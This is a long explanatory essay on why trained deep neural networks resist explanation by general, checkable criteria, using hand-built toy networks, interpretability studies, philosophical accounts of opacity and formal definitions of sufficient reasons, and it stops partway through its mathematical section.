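# Why the computations of deep neural networks are hard to explain by general criteria that people can check

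## What is known about a trained network and what is missing

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made up of many layers of simple units, with numerical settings that a computer works out from examples during training. These networks recognise tumours in X-ray images, turn speech into text and, as language models, write prose and computer code. Training alone determines what a network does, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Schubbach (2019) argues in *Judging Machines. Philosophical Aspects of Deep Learning* that a network's results therefore need a new form of justification.

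Anyone with a copy of a network can print out all its numbers and every step of the arithmetic that leads from an input to an output. Yet the engineers who built it usually cannot say what, in general, makes it report a tumour in one image and none in another. Philosophers call this opacity. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) traces attempts to explain neural networks back to the late 1980s. Since May 2018, the European Union's data protection regulation has obliged organisations that use personal data for automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

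### Neurons, layers and training

A network takes in numbers. For an image these are the brightness values of the pixels, for a text they are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and one formula covers the whole layer:

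h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases, and h is the list of outputs. ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each later layer takes the previous layer's h as its x, up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without ReLU, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

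The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The calculation that takes one input through all the layers is a forward pass.

Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs a forward pass on an example whose correct output the trainers have supplied, measures the error, uses calculus to find how the error would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a hidden neuron gives 1, the output weight attached to it is 0.6, and the correct output is 1. If nothing else contributes, the network's output is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.08, to 0.68. Training repeats this for all parameters over many examples, and each step is calculated to reduce the error at the output, without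 using any information about what a neuron stands for.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, distinguish the training procedure from the trained network. The procedure is transparent, and students often program it themselves in a first course, but the network is opaque even though its weights can be inspected. They compare it with Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 computer proof that four colours suffice for any map. The program checked 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month, far longer than any person could follow. Still, Appel and Haken could say at each moment which graph the program had reached and what stage the check was at, because it checked graphs as they would have done themselves. If a neural network were trained to sort graphs into four-colourable and not, one might still know which graph it was examining, but generally not how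 it evaluated that graph. Neither calculation can be followed to the end by hand, but Appel and Haken knew the rule that each step of their program served, while nobody knows this for the network.

### Two networks for one class

A network small enough to write on one line makes it easier to see what is missing. Suppose the network classifies toy blocks that are either red or blue and either cylinders or boxes. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and c be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. The network should output 1 for the class "red cylinder or blue box" and 0 for everything else.

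Network A has two hidden neurons, A1 = ReLU(r + c − 1) and A2 = ReLU(1 − r − c), and adds them:

y = ReLU(r + c − 1) + ReLU(1 − r − c)

Network B also has two, B1 = ReLU(r − c) and B2 = ReLU(c − r), and subtracts them from 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(r − c) − ReLU(c − r)

Each network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias in the output layer. In the layer formula, A's table W has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with biases −1 and 1. B's table has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both biases are zero.

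| Object | r | c | A1 | A2 | Output of A | B1 | B2 | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Networks A and B give the same output for each of the four objects, but they compute it differently. A1 is positive only for the red cylinder and A2 only for the blue box, so A's neurons detect the members of the class. B1 is positive only for the red box and B2 only for the blue cylinder, so B's neurons detect the exceptions, and B outputs 1 unless it detects one. Damage therefore affects the networks differently: fixing A1 at zero makes A reject red cylinders, while fixing B1 at zero makes B accept red boxes.

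The difference between the networks also shows on objects that were not part of the task. A purple block with half-rounded sides might have r = c = 0.5. Network A then gives ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) = 0 and network B gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which is the largest possible difference. The formulas simplify to |r + c − 1| for A and 1 − |r − c| for B. For inputs between 0 and 1, these are equal only where at least one input is exactly 0 or 1, and B's output is higher everywhere else. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as "in the class", A puts a quarter of all possible combinations in the class and B puts three quarters, so they give different answers for half of the combinations.

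Neither network is wrong about purple, because nobody specified the correct output for it. Training on the four original blocks could not have favoured one network for having a lower error, because both have zero error on those blocks.

### Calculation, information and criterion

For both networks, the calculation is completely known, because nine numbers and a formula determine the output for any r and c. Some of this detail is irrelevant to the function. Swapping A1 and A2, together with their weights, changes the printout but not what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings.

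Which information a network uses is a separate question. This network uses both colour and shape, since flipping either input flips the output for all four blocks. We learn little from this when there are only two inputs. We would learn more by finding out which of the hundreds of thousands of pixels in a medical image a network uses, because the printout does not show this. It contains a weight for every pixel, but a pixel with a non-zero weight may not affect the result, since later layers may cancel its effect.

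Someone who knows what information a network uses may still not know how the network sorts cases. Suppose two networks sort boxes and cylinders that are either red or blue. Network A picks out red cylinders and blue boxes, and network B picks out red boxes and blue cylinders. Both use colour and shape, but they always give opposite answers. Scoring how much each input contributed to the output (researchers call such a score an attribution) would not help either. Both networks treat colour and shape symmetrically, so a red cylinder's colour and shape would get equal scores within each network.

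The missing item is a criterion, meaning a general statement of what makes the network give an output. A person must be able to understand the statement, apply it to new cases and test it. For network A, one such statement is "the output rises as r + c gets further from 1". For network B, one is "the output rises as r and c get closer to each other". Both statements are short and cover purple blocks, and anyone with a copy of the corresponding network can try to refute them.

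Many true or plausible statements fall short of this. The table above is correct and easy to understand, but it does not cover a fifth object. The full list of parameters covers every new case and cannot be wrong, but past a certain size nobody understands it. "The network goes by the overall look of the block" is understandable and general, but no output could ever contradict it. The statement "the output is 1 when r and c are equal" does better because an output could contradict it. It holds for both networks on the four original blocks, but at r = c = 0.5 it holds only for B.

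Ras and colleagues compiled a similar list of demands from the literature on explanation methods. They put fidelity first, meaning agreement with what the network does with its inputs, and add that an explanation should be unambiguous, simple and able to answer many different questions, including questions about the model's behaviour as a whole. They also report that rules that account for one input and its near neighbours are more faithful to the network than rules meant to hold for all inputs. Fidelity is therefore hardest to achieve for general criteria, which have to hold for all inputs.

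Some models come with their criterion on display. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions, and for the blocks it needs only two lines:

- If the block is red, a cylinder gives 1 and a box gives 0.
- If the block is blue, a cylinder gives 0 and a box gives 1.

The text of this decision tree is both the calculation and the criterion. A reader can use it to sort a new block and can point to the line that decided where the block goes. The reader can also see that the tree has no line for purple blocks. If the tree said "if r is above 0.5" instead of "if the block is red", the reader could see just as easily where purple blocks go. Ras and colleagues write more generally that one can explain a decision tree's decision by going through the steps that led to it, but that one cannot do this with a deep network. This holds only for short trees, because readers could not follow a tree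 with a million branches either.

### Networks that nobody designed

The labels "detects members" and "detects exceptions" fit the neurons of A and B because both networks were built by hand to make a point. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a trained network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". XOR is the negation of the class above, so it picks out the red boxes and the blue cylinders.

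The network had so few neurons that the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations. They first looked for circuits, which are sets of neurons and connections that carry out a particular task. They tested each candidate by removing the rest of the network, and kept it if it still computed XOR without a mistake. They found 85 such circuits. Then they looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's outputs. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 different labelings. This gives more than 45,000 accounts of how six hidden neurons compute a function as simple as XOR, most of which contradict one another.

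The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two step-by-step procedures for XOR and looking for places in the network where changing a neuron's output had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. This did not help much, because both procedures fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. The median number of circuit-based accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but the researchers could detect no further drop beyond four functions.

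Méloux and colleagues allow that one may accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it, even if it isn't unique. For a criterion, this seems right up to a point. If two accounts of the inner workings predict the same output for every possible input, they support the same criterion and nobody has to choose between them. The choice matters when the accounts agree on familiar cases but differ on new ones, and then a further test can decide between them.

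The researchers also acknowledge that their networks are toys and that large language models may behave differently, although they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. But they could search only its last few layers, which have at most three neurons each, so we can conclude little from this about layers with thousands of neurons.

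### From nine parameters to a trillion

Networks in practical use have layers with thousands of neurons. A current example is Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral that handles text and images. It has open weights, so anyone may download its parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release on 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) puts the total at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Only some are active because the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which the network contains many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and selects a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K3, a larger model of the same kind released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and selects 16 out of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

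A person reading one parameter per second without a break would need about 1,650 years to read the active part of Mistral's model and about 33,000 years to read all of it. A computer can do this reading, so the time it would take a person is the lesser difficulty.

More importantly, the quantities inside a large network have no assigned meanings. In networks A and B, every hidden neuron works directly on r and c, and someone decided beforehand that r means red. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version of that model has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so a list of 7,168 numbers passes from layer to layer for each piece of text. The numbers that arrive at layer 40 are the results of layer 39, and nobody assigned them a meaning. A sentence like "this neuron responds when r + c exceeds 1" tells readers little unless they know what r and c stand for.

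The number of formulas in an exact description can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A plain ReLU network applies one linear formula for each combination of neurons that are above zero. Network A needs two formulas, r + c − 1 where the sum of the inputs exceeds 1 and 1 − r − c where it is less than 1. With n hidden neurons there can be as many as 2ⁿ combinations, and for 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A complete set of rules in the style of the decision tree exists in principle for such a network, but it would be too long to write down.

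Finally, nobody can check every possible input to a network that works on even small images. The blocks come in only four kinds, but a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, about the smallest size that researchers use for handwritten digits, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or roughly 10²³⁶. Someone who proposes a criterion for such a network can test it on a sample but must argue that it holds for the rest. A and B show how much two functions can differ outside the sample on which they agree.

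### Two routes to a criterion

One way to look for a criterion is to find a statement, or a much simpler model, that captures what the whole network does from input to output. Simplifying network A to |r + c − 1| is a small example. For larger networks, Ras and colleagues describe an old technique that its inventors presented as a learning task. Without examining the network's internals, one feeds it inputs, records the outputs, and has a second program learn readable rules that reproduce them.

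The alternative is to explain single elements first and then combine the explanations. An element may be an input pixel, a neuron, or a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents in one neuron or in a pattern across many. One such explanation is that A1 stands for red cylinders, A2 stands for blue boxes, and the output adds the two. Rule extraction can also work this way, with a program deriving rules for each layer and then merging them into one set.

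Both can be wrong even for the blocks. "Colour and shape match" correctly summarises the whole of network A for the four blocks but is false for the purple one. "A1 detects red cylinders" is also correct for all four, but A1 is above zero whenever r + c exceeds 1. That includes a fully red block with slightly rounded edges, which most people would call a box. Both mistakes are easy to find and fix because we can check the descriptions against the formula, which is short enough to understand.

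A model with a trillion parameters also has a formula, but the formula doesn't help people find a criterion they can check. Sceptics conclude that neither route works, because the whole is too large for anyone to grasp and a single element has no definite meaning apart from the rest. The blocks example only partly supports them. Both routes lead to a criterion when there are nine parameters, so if they fail by the time there are a trillion, sceptics need to explain at what size they fail and why.

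## Philosophical accounts of why knowing the computation is not enough

Arno Schubbach, who calls deep networks "judging machines", argues that nobody can explain or justify their outputs by pointing to a predefined procedure, because the networks get their function from training. Size is another possible reason why a network's formula does not help people.

A program that calculates income tax might have a line that charges 40 percent on income above a threshold, because the law sets that rate. The line explains why the program charged someone a particular amount, and the law justifies the charge. A network trained on old tax bills might produce the same amount, but its parameters have their values because those values lowered the error on the old bills. That reason is the same for every bill, so it cannot explain why one person pays more than another. A low error on old bills also does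 not establish that a new bill is lawful.

Schubbach uses Immanuel Kant's analysis of judgment to determine what type of judgment neural networks can make and what would justify it. *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective* (2024) applies Kant's four categories of judgment to neural networks. Yim (2022) describes Kant's distinction between determinative judgment, in which we apply a concept we already have, and reflective judgment, in which we start from particular cases and have to find the concept. For example, a botanist makes determinative judgments when using an identification key and reflective judgments when working out which unknown plants belong together.

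Training resembles the work of the botanist without a key, because it starts from examples and has no rule for sorting them. But the botanist forms a concept that she can teach to others, while training produces a list of numbers. The trainers used the concept "tumour" to label the images, but the network received only the labelled images and may have learned to separate them by some other property that happened to go with tumours.

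Still, training cannot be the whole reason for opacity. A short decision tree that a computer learned from examples is as readable as one that a person wrote. Some programs that nobody trained are also opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that this is true of simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These simulations calculate the plasma's behaviour from known physics, yet the modellers do not fully understand which features make them succeed or fail. Schubbach's argument therefore works better for justification than for explanation, because someone who reads a learned decision tree knows its rule but still needs evidence that the rule is a good one.

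### What philosophers mean by opacity

Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into philosophy in his work on computer simulations, where people cannot directly inspect most of the steps. Under Humphreys's later definition, which Müller (2025) quotes in *Deep opacity in AI*, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a person, and it can disappear when the person learns more.

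Whether a computation is opaque depends largely on which elements count as relevant. A printout removes the opacity for anyone with enough time to read it if only the arithmetic steps count, but it may not help at all if the general rule behind the steps counts too. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replaced "relevant elements" with the steps of a justification, which a person must be able to access and survey. Müller prefers their version because people who ask why a bank rejected their application want reasons that justify the decision, and a list of causes would not satisfy them.

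Kathleen Creel separates three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. For network A, which classified toy blocks, the algorithm is "measure how far r + c is from 1", and its two hidden neurons carry this out. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies Creel's distinction to deep networks. He concludes that nobody can know which algorithm a network follows, because it developed during training, or how the weights implement it. This conclusion is too strong for very small networks, because people can simplify their formulas by hand. Experiments will have to determine whether researchers can recover the algorithms of larger networks.

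The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed two tests of a model's transparency. The first is whether a person can simulate the whole model by working through every step from input to output in a reasonable time, and the second is whether a person can break it into parts that each have an intuitive meaning. John Zerilli makes a similar distinction. According to Duede, Zerilli calls a model fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately grasp how it gets from inputs to outputs, and intelligible if a person can work out how its parts relate. A formula that predicts a house's price by adding up 10,000 weighted properties is intelligible but not fathomable. Duede thinks deep networks are neither. He calls them mathematically transparent but says there is no general way to translate their mathematics into terms that people understand.

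In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes between how a network learns and what it has learned. He holds that networks are uniquely opaque because they arise automatically. He also describes them as instrumental, meaning that they can predict without explaining. A complete record of training would show how each parameter got its value, but not what the parameters jointly represent.

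Other authors sort cases by who lacks the knowledge and what they need it for. Müller calls opacity shallow when, for example, a bank could find out why its system rejected a customer but does not tell the customer. Opacity is standard when the bank's own experts do not know, and deep when nobody could know. His example of deep opacity is whether a set of personal data is truly anonymous, which depends on analysis methods not yet invented and on other data that someone might combine with it. When nobody knows a criterion that explains a network's computation, the opacity is standard. The network already gives a definite output for every input, so there is a fact to discover, and Müller's reasons for thinking that deep opacity cannot be removed do not apply.

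Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to calling any model transparent or opaque in itself. They point out that researchers who study human vision may find a deep network more transparent than a set of rules, because the network also suggests how something like a brain could do the same task. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, since neither reveals the mechanism. This is a good reason to specify what one wants to know when calling a model transparent, since a short decision tree can make clear how it reaches its outputs without explaining the disease.

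### Søgaard's test

None of these definitions identifies the property that makes deep networks opaque. Doboszewski and Elder refer readers to Anders Søgaard, who examined five candidate properties. He calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it gives its outputs, as a criterion would, and "training-opaque" if they cannot explain how its parameters came from the training data.

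To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds only that property to a model that everyone finds transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He argues that removing a property from a network and checking whether the network becomes readable would mislead us if opacity had several causes. A book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard when an editor shortens the sentences.

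He starts with small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier treats each property of an input as separate evidence. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, it estimates from past reviews how often each word occurs in each kind, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new review.

| Added property | Søgaard's main reason | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
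|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nobody can keep track of millions of nested questions, but each parameter is still easy to calculate from the data | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values can vary smoothly) | Small Naive Bayes classifiers use probabilities and stay readable | No | No |
| Non-linearity | Small decision trees are non-linear | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities have no assigned meaning) | Scientists often combine several quantities into a new one | No | No |
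| Incrementality (training takes examples in batches, in some order) | The order can change the final parameters, but it doesn't matter for reading them | No | Yes, unless every order leads to the same model |

For non-linearity, Søgaard gives a chain of two simple functions of the kind that networks use. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second takes the result, y, and turns it into 4y + 3 if y is above 15 and otherwise leaves it alone. With a little work, we can see that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Three or more such functions would take longer to work out, but he thinks that this is again a matter of size.

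His argument about incrementality also bears on Schubbach's. In principle, the random initialization before training could happen to produce the parameters of a trained network. That network would be just as hard to interpret as the trained one, so how the parameters arose doesn't affect whether anyone can explain what the network does now. It does affect justification, because training on many examples, unlike a lucky draw, is a reason to expect good outputs on similar cases.

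Søgaard uses film reviews of increasing length to argue that size makes models inference-opaque. A 50-word review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. One can still say that the eight positive words outweigh the four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the relevant words become too many to hold in short-term memory. Sometimes a few words are enough to explain the result, but often no short list is. Søgaard knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, and his "bold empirical hypothesis" is that none exists. He acknowledges that he has not proved that size is the only cause.

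### Is the missing criterion only a long one?

If Søgaard is right, a criterion for a large network might exist but be too long to use. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the length of a criterion. Suppose a network has a million inputs, each 0 or 1, gives every input a weight of 1, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 500,000. It has more than a million parameters, but we can describe it completely by saying that it outputs 1 exactly when more than half of its inputs are 1. Size makes a network opaque only when the parameters have no pattern that allows a shorter description.

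The long Naive Bayes classifier is also less opaque than it seems. Its criterion is that the evidence for a positive review outweighs the evidence against it, and a list gives the evidence each word provides. Readers can use a list of a million words without memorising it, as they use a dictionary. They can look up "dull", see that it counts against a positive review, and check this against past reviews. A person can therefore understand the criterion, test it entry by entry and apply it with the help of a computer.

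A deep network does not come with such a list, because what a neuron's output contributes depends on later layers. Søgaard's test does not isolate this difference. He shows that quantities without an assigned meaning do not make a small model opaque, but the relevant comparison is between two large models, one with parts that people can read separately and one without. He considers the objection that several properties might cause opacity together, and answers that other methods combine size, instrumentality and incrementality, yet people usually consider some of them transparent. One is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that grows as new data arrive. But he calls only the small forests clearly transparent, and these lack the size that is supposed to contribute to opacity.

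Boge's view suggests another reason why description length is only part of the answer. Søgaard defends instrumentality with the example of mass, which we can calculate from volume and density. We easily accept mass as a compound quantity because it has two ingredients and we know both. If a quantity inside a network depends on 10,000 pixels in a complicated way, Søgaard would say that the combination is too large. But the length of a description depends on the available concepts. People who have the concept of a cat can describe all pictures of cats in one word, while a description by pixel values would be enormous.

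A network's criterion might therefore be short when stated in concepts, even if it is long when stated in pixels. To state it in concepts, people must find out which of their existing concepts fit, or form new ones if none do. Boge emphasises the difficulty of forming new concepts. He expects it to arise when scientists use networks to explore data without labels, because a network may find a useful pattern before anyone has the concepts to understand the mechanism behind it. He thinks this could create an unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation.

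If the criterion is merely long, a faster reader or a better computer would help, but if the concepts are missing, even a reader with unlimited time and memory could go through every number and still not have a statement to teach to others. Neither Søgaard nor Boge can settle by argument alone which situation holds for a particular network. Mathematicians can prove how much computation certain explanations require, but finding out which concepts, if any, a network's internal quantities correspond to takes experiments.

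### Brevity against faithfulness

Søgaard's own remedy for inference-opacity is to replace a network with a smaller description. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a one-page summary leaves out a lot, and a half-page summary leaves out more. One can write the task as a formula. Among all candidate descriptions g of a network f, look for the one that makes

D(f, g) + λ × S(g)

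as small as possible. D measures how much g's outputs differ from the network's, S is the size of the description, and λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much accuracy one is willing to give up for brevity.

Network A illustrates a difficulty with D. As before, r and c can take any value from 0 to 1, and A puts a block in the class if its output is at least 0.5. Here are three descriptions:

- No block is in the class.
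- A block is in the class if r and c are both above 0.5 or both below it.
- A block is in the class if r + c is at least 1.5 or at most 0.5.

The last description is always correct. "No block is in the class" is wrong for the quarter of all combinations that A puts in the class. The middle description, which amounts to "colour and shape match", is also wrong for a quarter, because it puts half of all combinations in the class, including the quarter that A accepts. The two are therefore equally faithful over all combinations. On the four original blocks, however, "colour and shape match" makes no mistakes, while "no block is in the class" is wrong about two. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires deciding which inputs matter, and the formula does not specify which.

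There is no trade-off in this example, because the correct description is about as short as the one that matches colour and shape. A trade-off arises only when no short description is faithful. Søgaard acknowledges that large networks are still far from having short, faithful descriptions. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

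Zerilli, by contrast, thinks it is broadly right to put ease of understanding before completeness. He observes that researchers who try to explain networks have had to do this, so many of their explanations have no fuller and more faithful account behind them, which critics see as a failing. The approach is reasonable if the explanation should help a user decide whether to appeal against a decision, but risky if someone relies on the explanation to predict what the network will do in a new case. Segessenmann (2023) similarly warns that bold claims to have "explained" a network often overlook the gap between the explanation offered and the one people need.

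### Categories without a definition

Perhaps the demand for general criteria is unreasonable, because many everyday categories have none. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, published in 1953, was the word "game". Not all games have winners, some take skill and others luck, and people can play some alone. He found no property common to all games, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. In related experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and that the members of a category they find typical tend to share more properties with the other members. If a network learned to recognise games from examples, nobody should expect to find a definition of "game" in it.

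The objection succeeds against anyone who looks for a single property that all members share, but a criterion can take other forms. For example, a category might include everything that has at least three of five properties. Of the 32 possible combinations, 16 qualify. No property is common to all 16 or sufficient by itself, so this is a family resemblance in Wittgenstein's sense. Yet "at least three of these five" is a short general statement that anyone can apply to a new case and test.

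A rule based on typical examples, such as "call it a bird if it resembles a robin more than it resembles a bat", also becomes testable once someone specifies how to measure resemblance. In a network, resemblance can be calculated by comparing the thousands of internal numbers computed for each image, but the result does not help people judge a new image for themselves unless they know what the numbers stand for. A criterion for a concept based on family resemblance is therefore still possible, but it will probably involve many properties and a way of weighing them, and those properties remain difficult to find.

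### People who cannot state their own rules

People also sort cases without being able to say how. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) discusses Gilbert Ryle's idea of "knowing how", which he illustrated with witty people who make good jokes but have no recipe for them. In the 1970s, researchers who tried to build computer programs from experts' rules found that the experts very often could not say what rules they followed, if any.

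Søgaard argues that people are more opaque than networks. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with breathing problems at night, and she diagnoses apnoea. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, and nobody can look up the answer in her brain. If a network had made the diagnosis, we could inspect every step of its computation and run it again with the eyebrows edited out of Eric's picture. Mary can't judge his case afresh because she has already seen him.

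This comparison is a reply to people who would replace a network with a doctor on the grounds that the doctor is transparent. Müller mentions a similar argument, that we hold machines to a double standard, and notes that the demands on people also vary: we expect careful reasons from a court and much less in everyday life. But the fact that Mary is opaque does not give us a criterion for explaining the network. Mary's colleagues also think about patients in much the same concepts as she does, so they can guess what might mislead her, whereas if a network relies on something people have no word for, nobody will think of editing it out.

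Ryle believed that one can often extract the principles of a practice from the work of people who are good at it. For example, children learn to speak before anyone teaches them grammar, but grammarians can still write down the rules. Even if an expert has not stated a rule or cannot state it, someone else may be able to find it, and the same may be true of the rules in a network.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* accepts that networks have knowledge how, which we can check by testing their performance, but argues that opaque networks do not generally provide "knowledge with a rationale". It uses an example from Leibniz to show why a rationale is valuable. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but this rule fails in Nova Zembla, islands so far north that the sun stays up for weeks in summer. More observations at home would not have revealed the mistake,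 whereas a theory of the Earth's rotation predicts where the rule will fail. Similarly, a network may perform perfectly on thousands of test images from one hospital but fail at another, and its users could foresee this only if they had a criterion.

### Evidence about the world instead of a view inside

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan questions whether scientists need to see inside a model when they use it to understand a phenomenon such as a disease. She argues that opacity is less of a limit on their understanding than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

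Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coins lie on a checkerboard. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, the coin moves to the nearest free square, until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can be in a local minority without having to move. Everybody can understand the model, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. It could help to explain actual segregation only once there was evidence that similar preferences about neighbours influence where people move. It does not matter for this explanation whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, or in which order the coins move. A model can therefore be transparent without explaining anything real, and hiding some of its details need not reduce what we learn from it.

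Sullivan also discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them for 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It improved predictive accuracy by 15 percent. One of its developers said that they can build such models without knowing how the models work. According to Sullivan, the network still shows that many different illnesses can be predicted from past records alone. It does not explain why a particular patient became ill, and she argues that this is mainly because evidence about causes is missing, rather than because the calculation is hidden.

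This is a strong reply to the claim that opaque models cannot contribute to science. It does not explain what makes a network give its outputs, and Sullivan says that hidden details can prevent us from understanding how a model works. Whether a model can contribute to science is also harder to separate from how it works than her example suggests. Scientists could test Schelling's model because they knew which preference to look for in real people. To test whether Deep Patient has found a cause of schizophrenia, they would first need to know what it found in the records. Sullivan accepts some of this, since she thinks that understanding would be very limited if we knew only a network's inputs and outputs, and that users need at least a rough idea of whether it relies on the relevant features or on stand-ins for them.

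Scientists sometimes do not need to know the network's criterion because something else justifies the result. Duede describes a case from knot theory, a branch of mathematics. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. By measuring how sensitive the network's error was to each property, they found that three properties mattered most. They combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and formulated a conjecture about it. A mathematical claim is justified by its proof, so the network's opacity could not undermine the result. The inputs were also quantities that mathematicians had already defined, which made it easier to turn what they learned from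 the network into a statement that people could check.

Doboszewski and Elder make a similar argument about images of black holes. Astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse them, and the famous 2019 image used observations from 2017. Networks could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust networks where other methods provide independent checks, and they see little need to explain how the networks work in those cases. They add that scientists trusted microscopes before understanding how microscopes work. The argument is convincing for cases that the other methods cover. Beyond those cases, astronomers have to judge whether a new observation is similar enough to the ones they have checked, and without a criterion they don't know which similarities affect the network's output.

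*Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a 2025 paper by Claus Beisbart, begins with weather-forecasting networks that predict four variables, such as temperature near the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The researchers combined 32 networks and obtained forecasts only slightly worse than those they used for comparison. Beisbart relates such successes to what philosophers have regarded as understanding, including knowledge of laws of nature, causes and mechanisms. Meteorologists already have physical laws for the atmosphere, and they can check a network's forecast against tomorrow's weather. This gives them Sullivan's link between model and world to a degree that few other users of networks have. But they still do not know which patterns in today's weather make the network predict a storm, or whether it would respond to the same patterns in a climate unlike the one in its training data.

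## Mathematical results on what explanations can and cannot deliver

Once someone has defined exactly what counts as an explanation, mathematicians can determine whether one exists and how much work it would take to find it. A definition of opacity does not tell us either of these things. Most of the theorems are about explanations of single outputs, so applying them to general criteria requires a further argument.

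### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes a classifier's output whatever the remaining inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. An editor might tell an author that any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is rejected, regardless of its content.

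For a formal definition, let M be a model that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. Choose an input x and a set S of positions in it. The values of x at these positions are a sufficient reason for the output M(x) if

M(z) = M(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

The inputs z that agree with x on S are called completions, because each of them fills in the missing positions in some way.

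For network A and the red cylinder, the input is r = 1 and c = 1, and the output is 1. Fixing only r = 1 does not guarantee this output, because a red box also has r = 1 and gets 0. Fixing only c = 1 does not guarantee it either, because a blue cylinder gets 0. The only sufficient reason therefore contains both inputs. Other models have several sufficient reasons for the same output. If a model accepts every object with at least three of five properties, an object with all five has ten smallest sufficient reasons, one for each choice of three properties.

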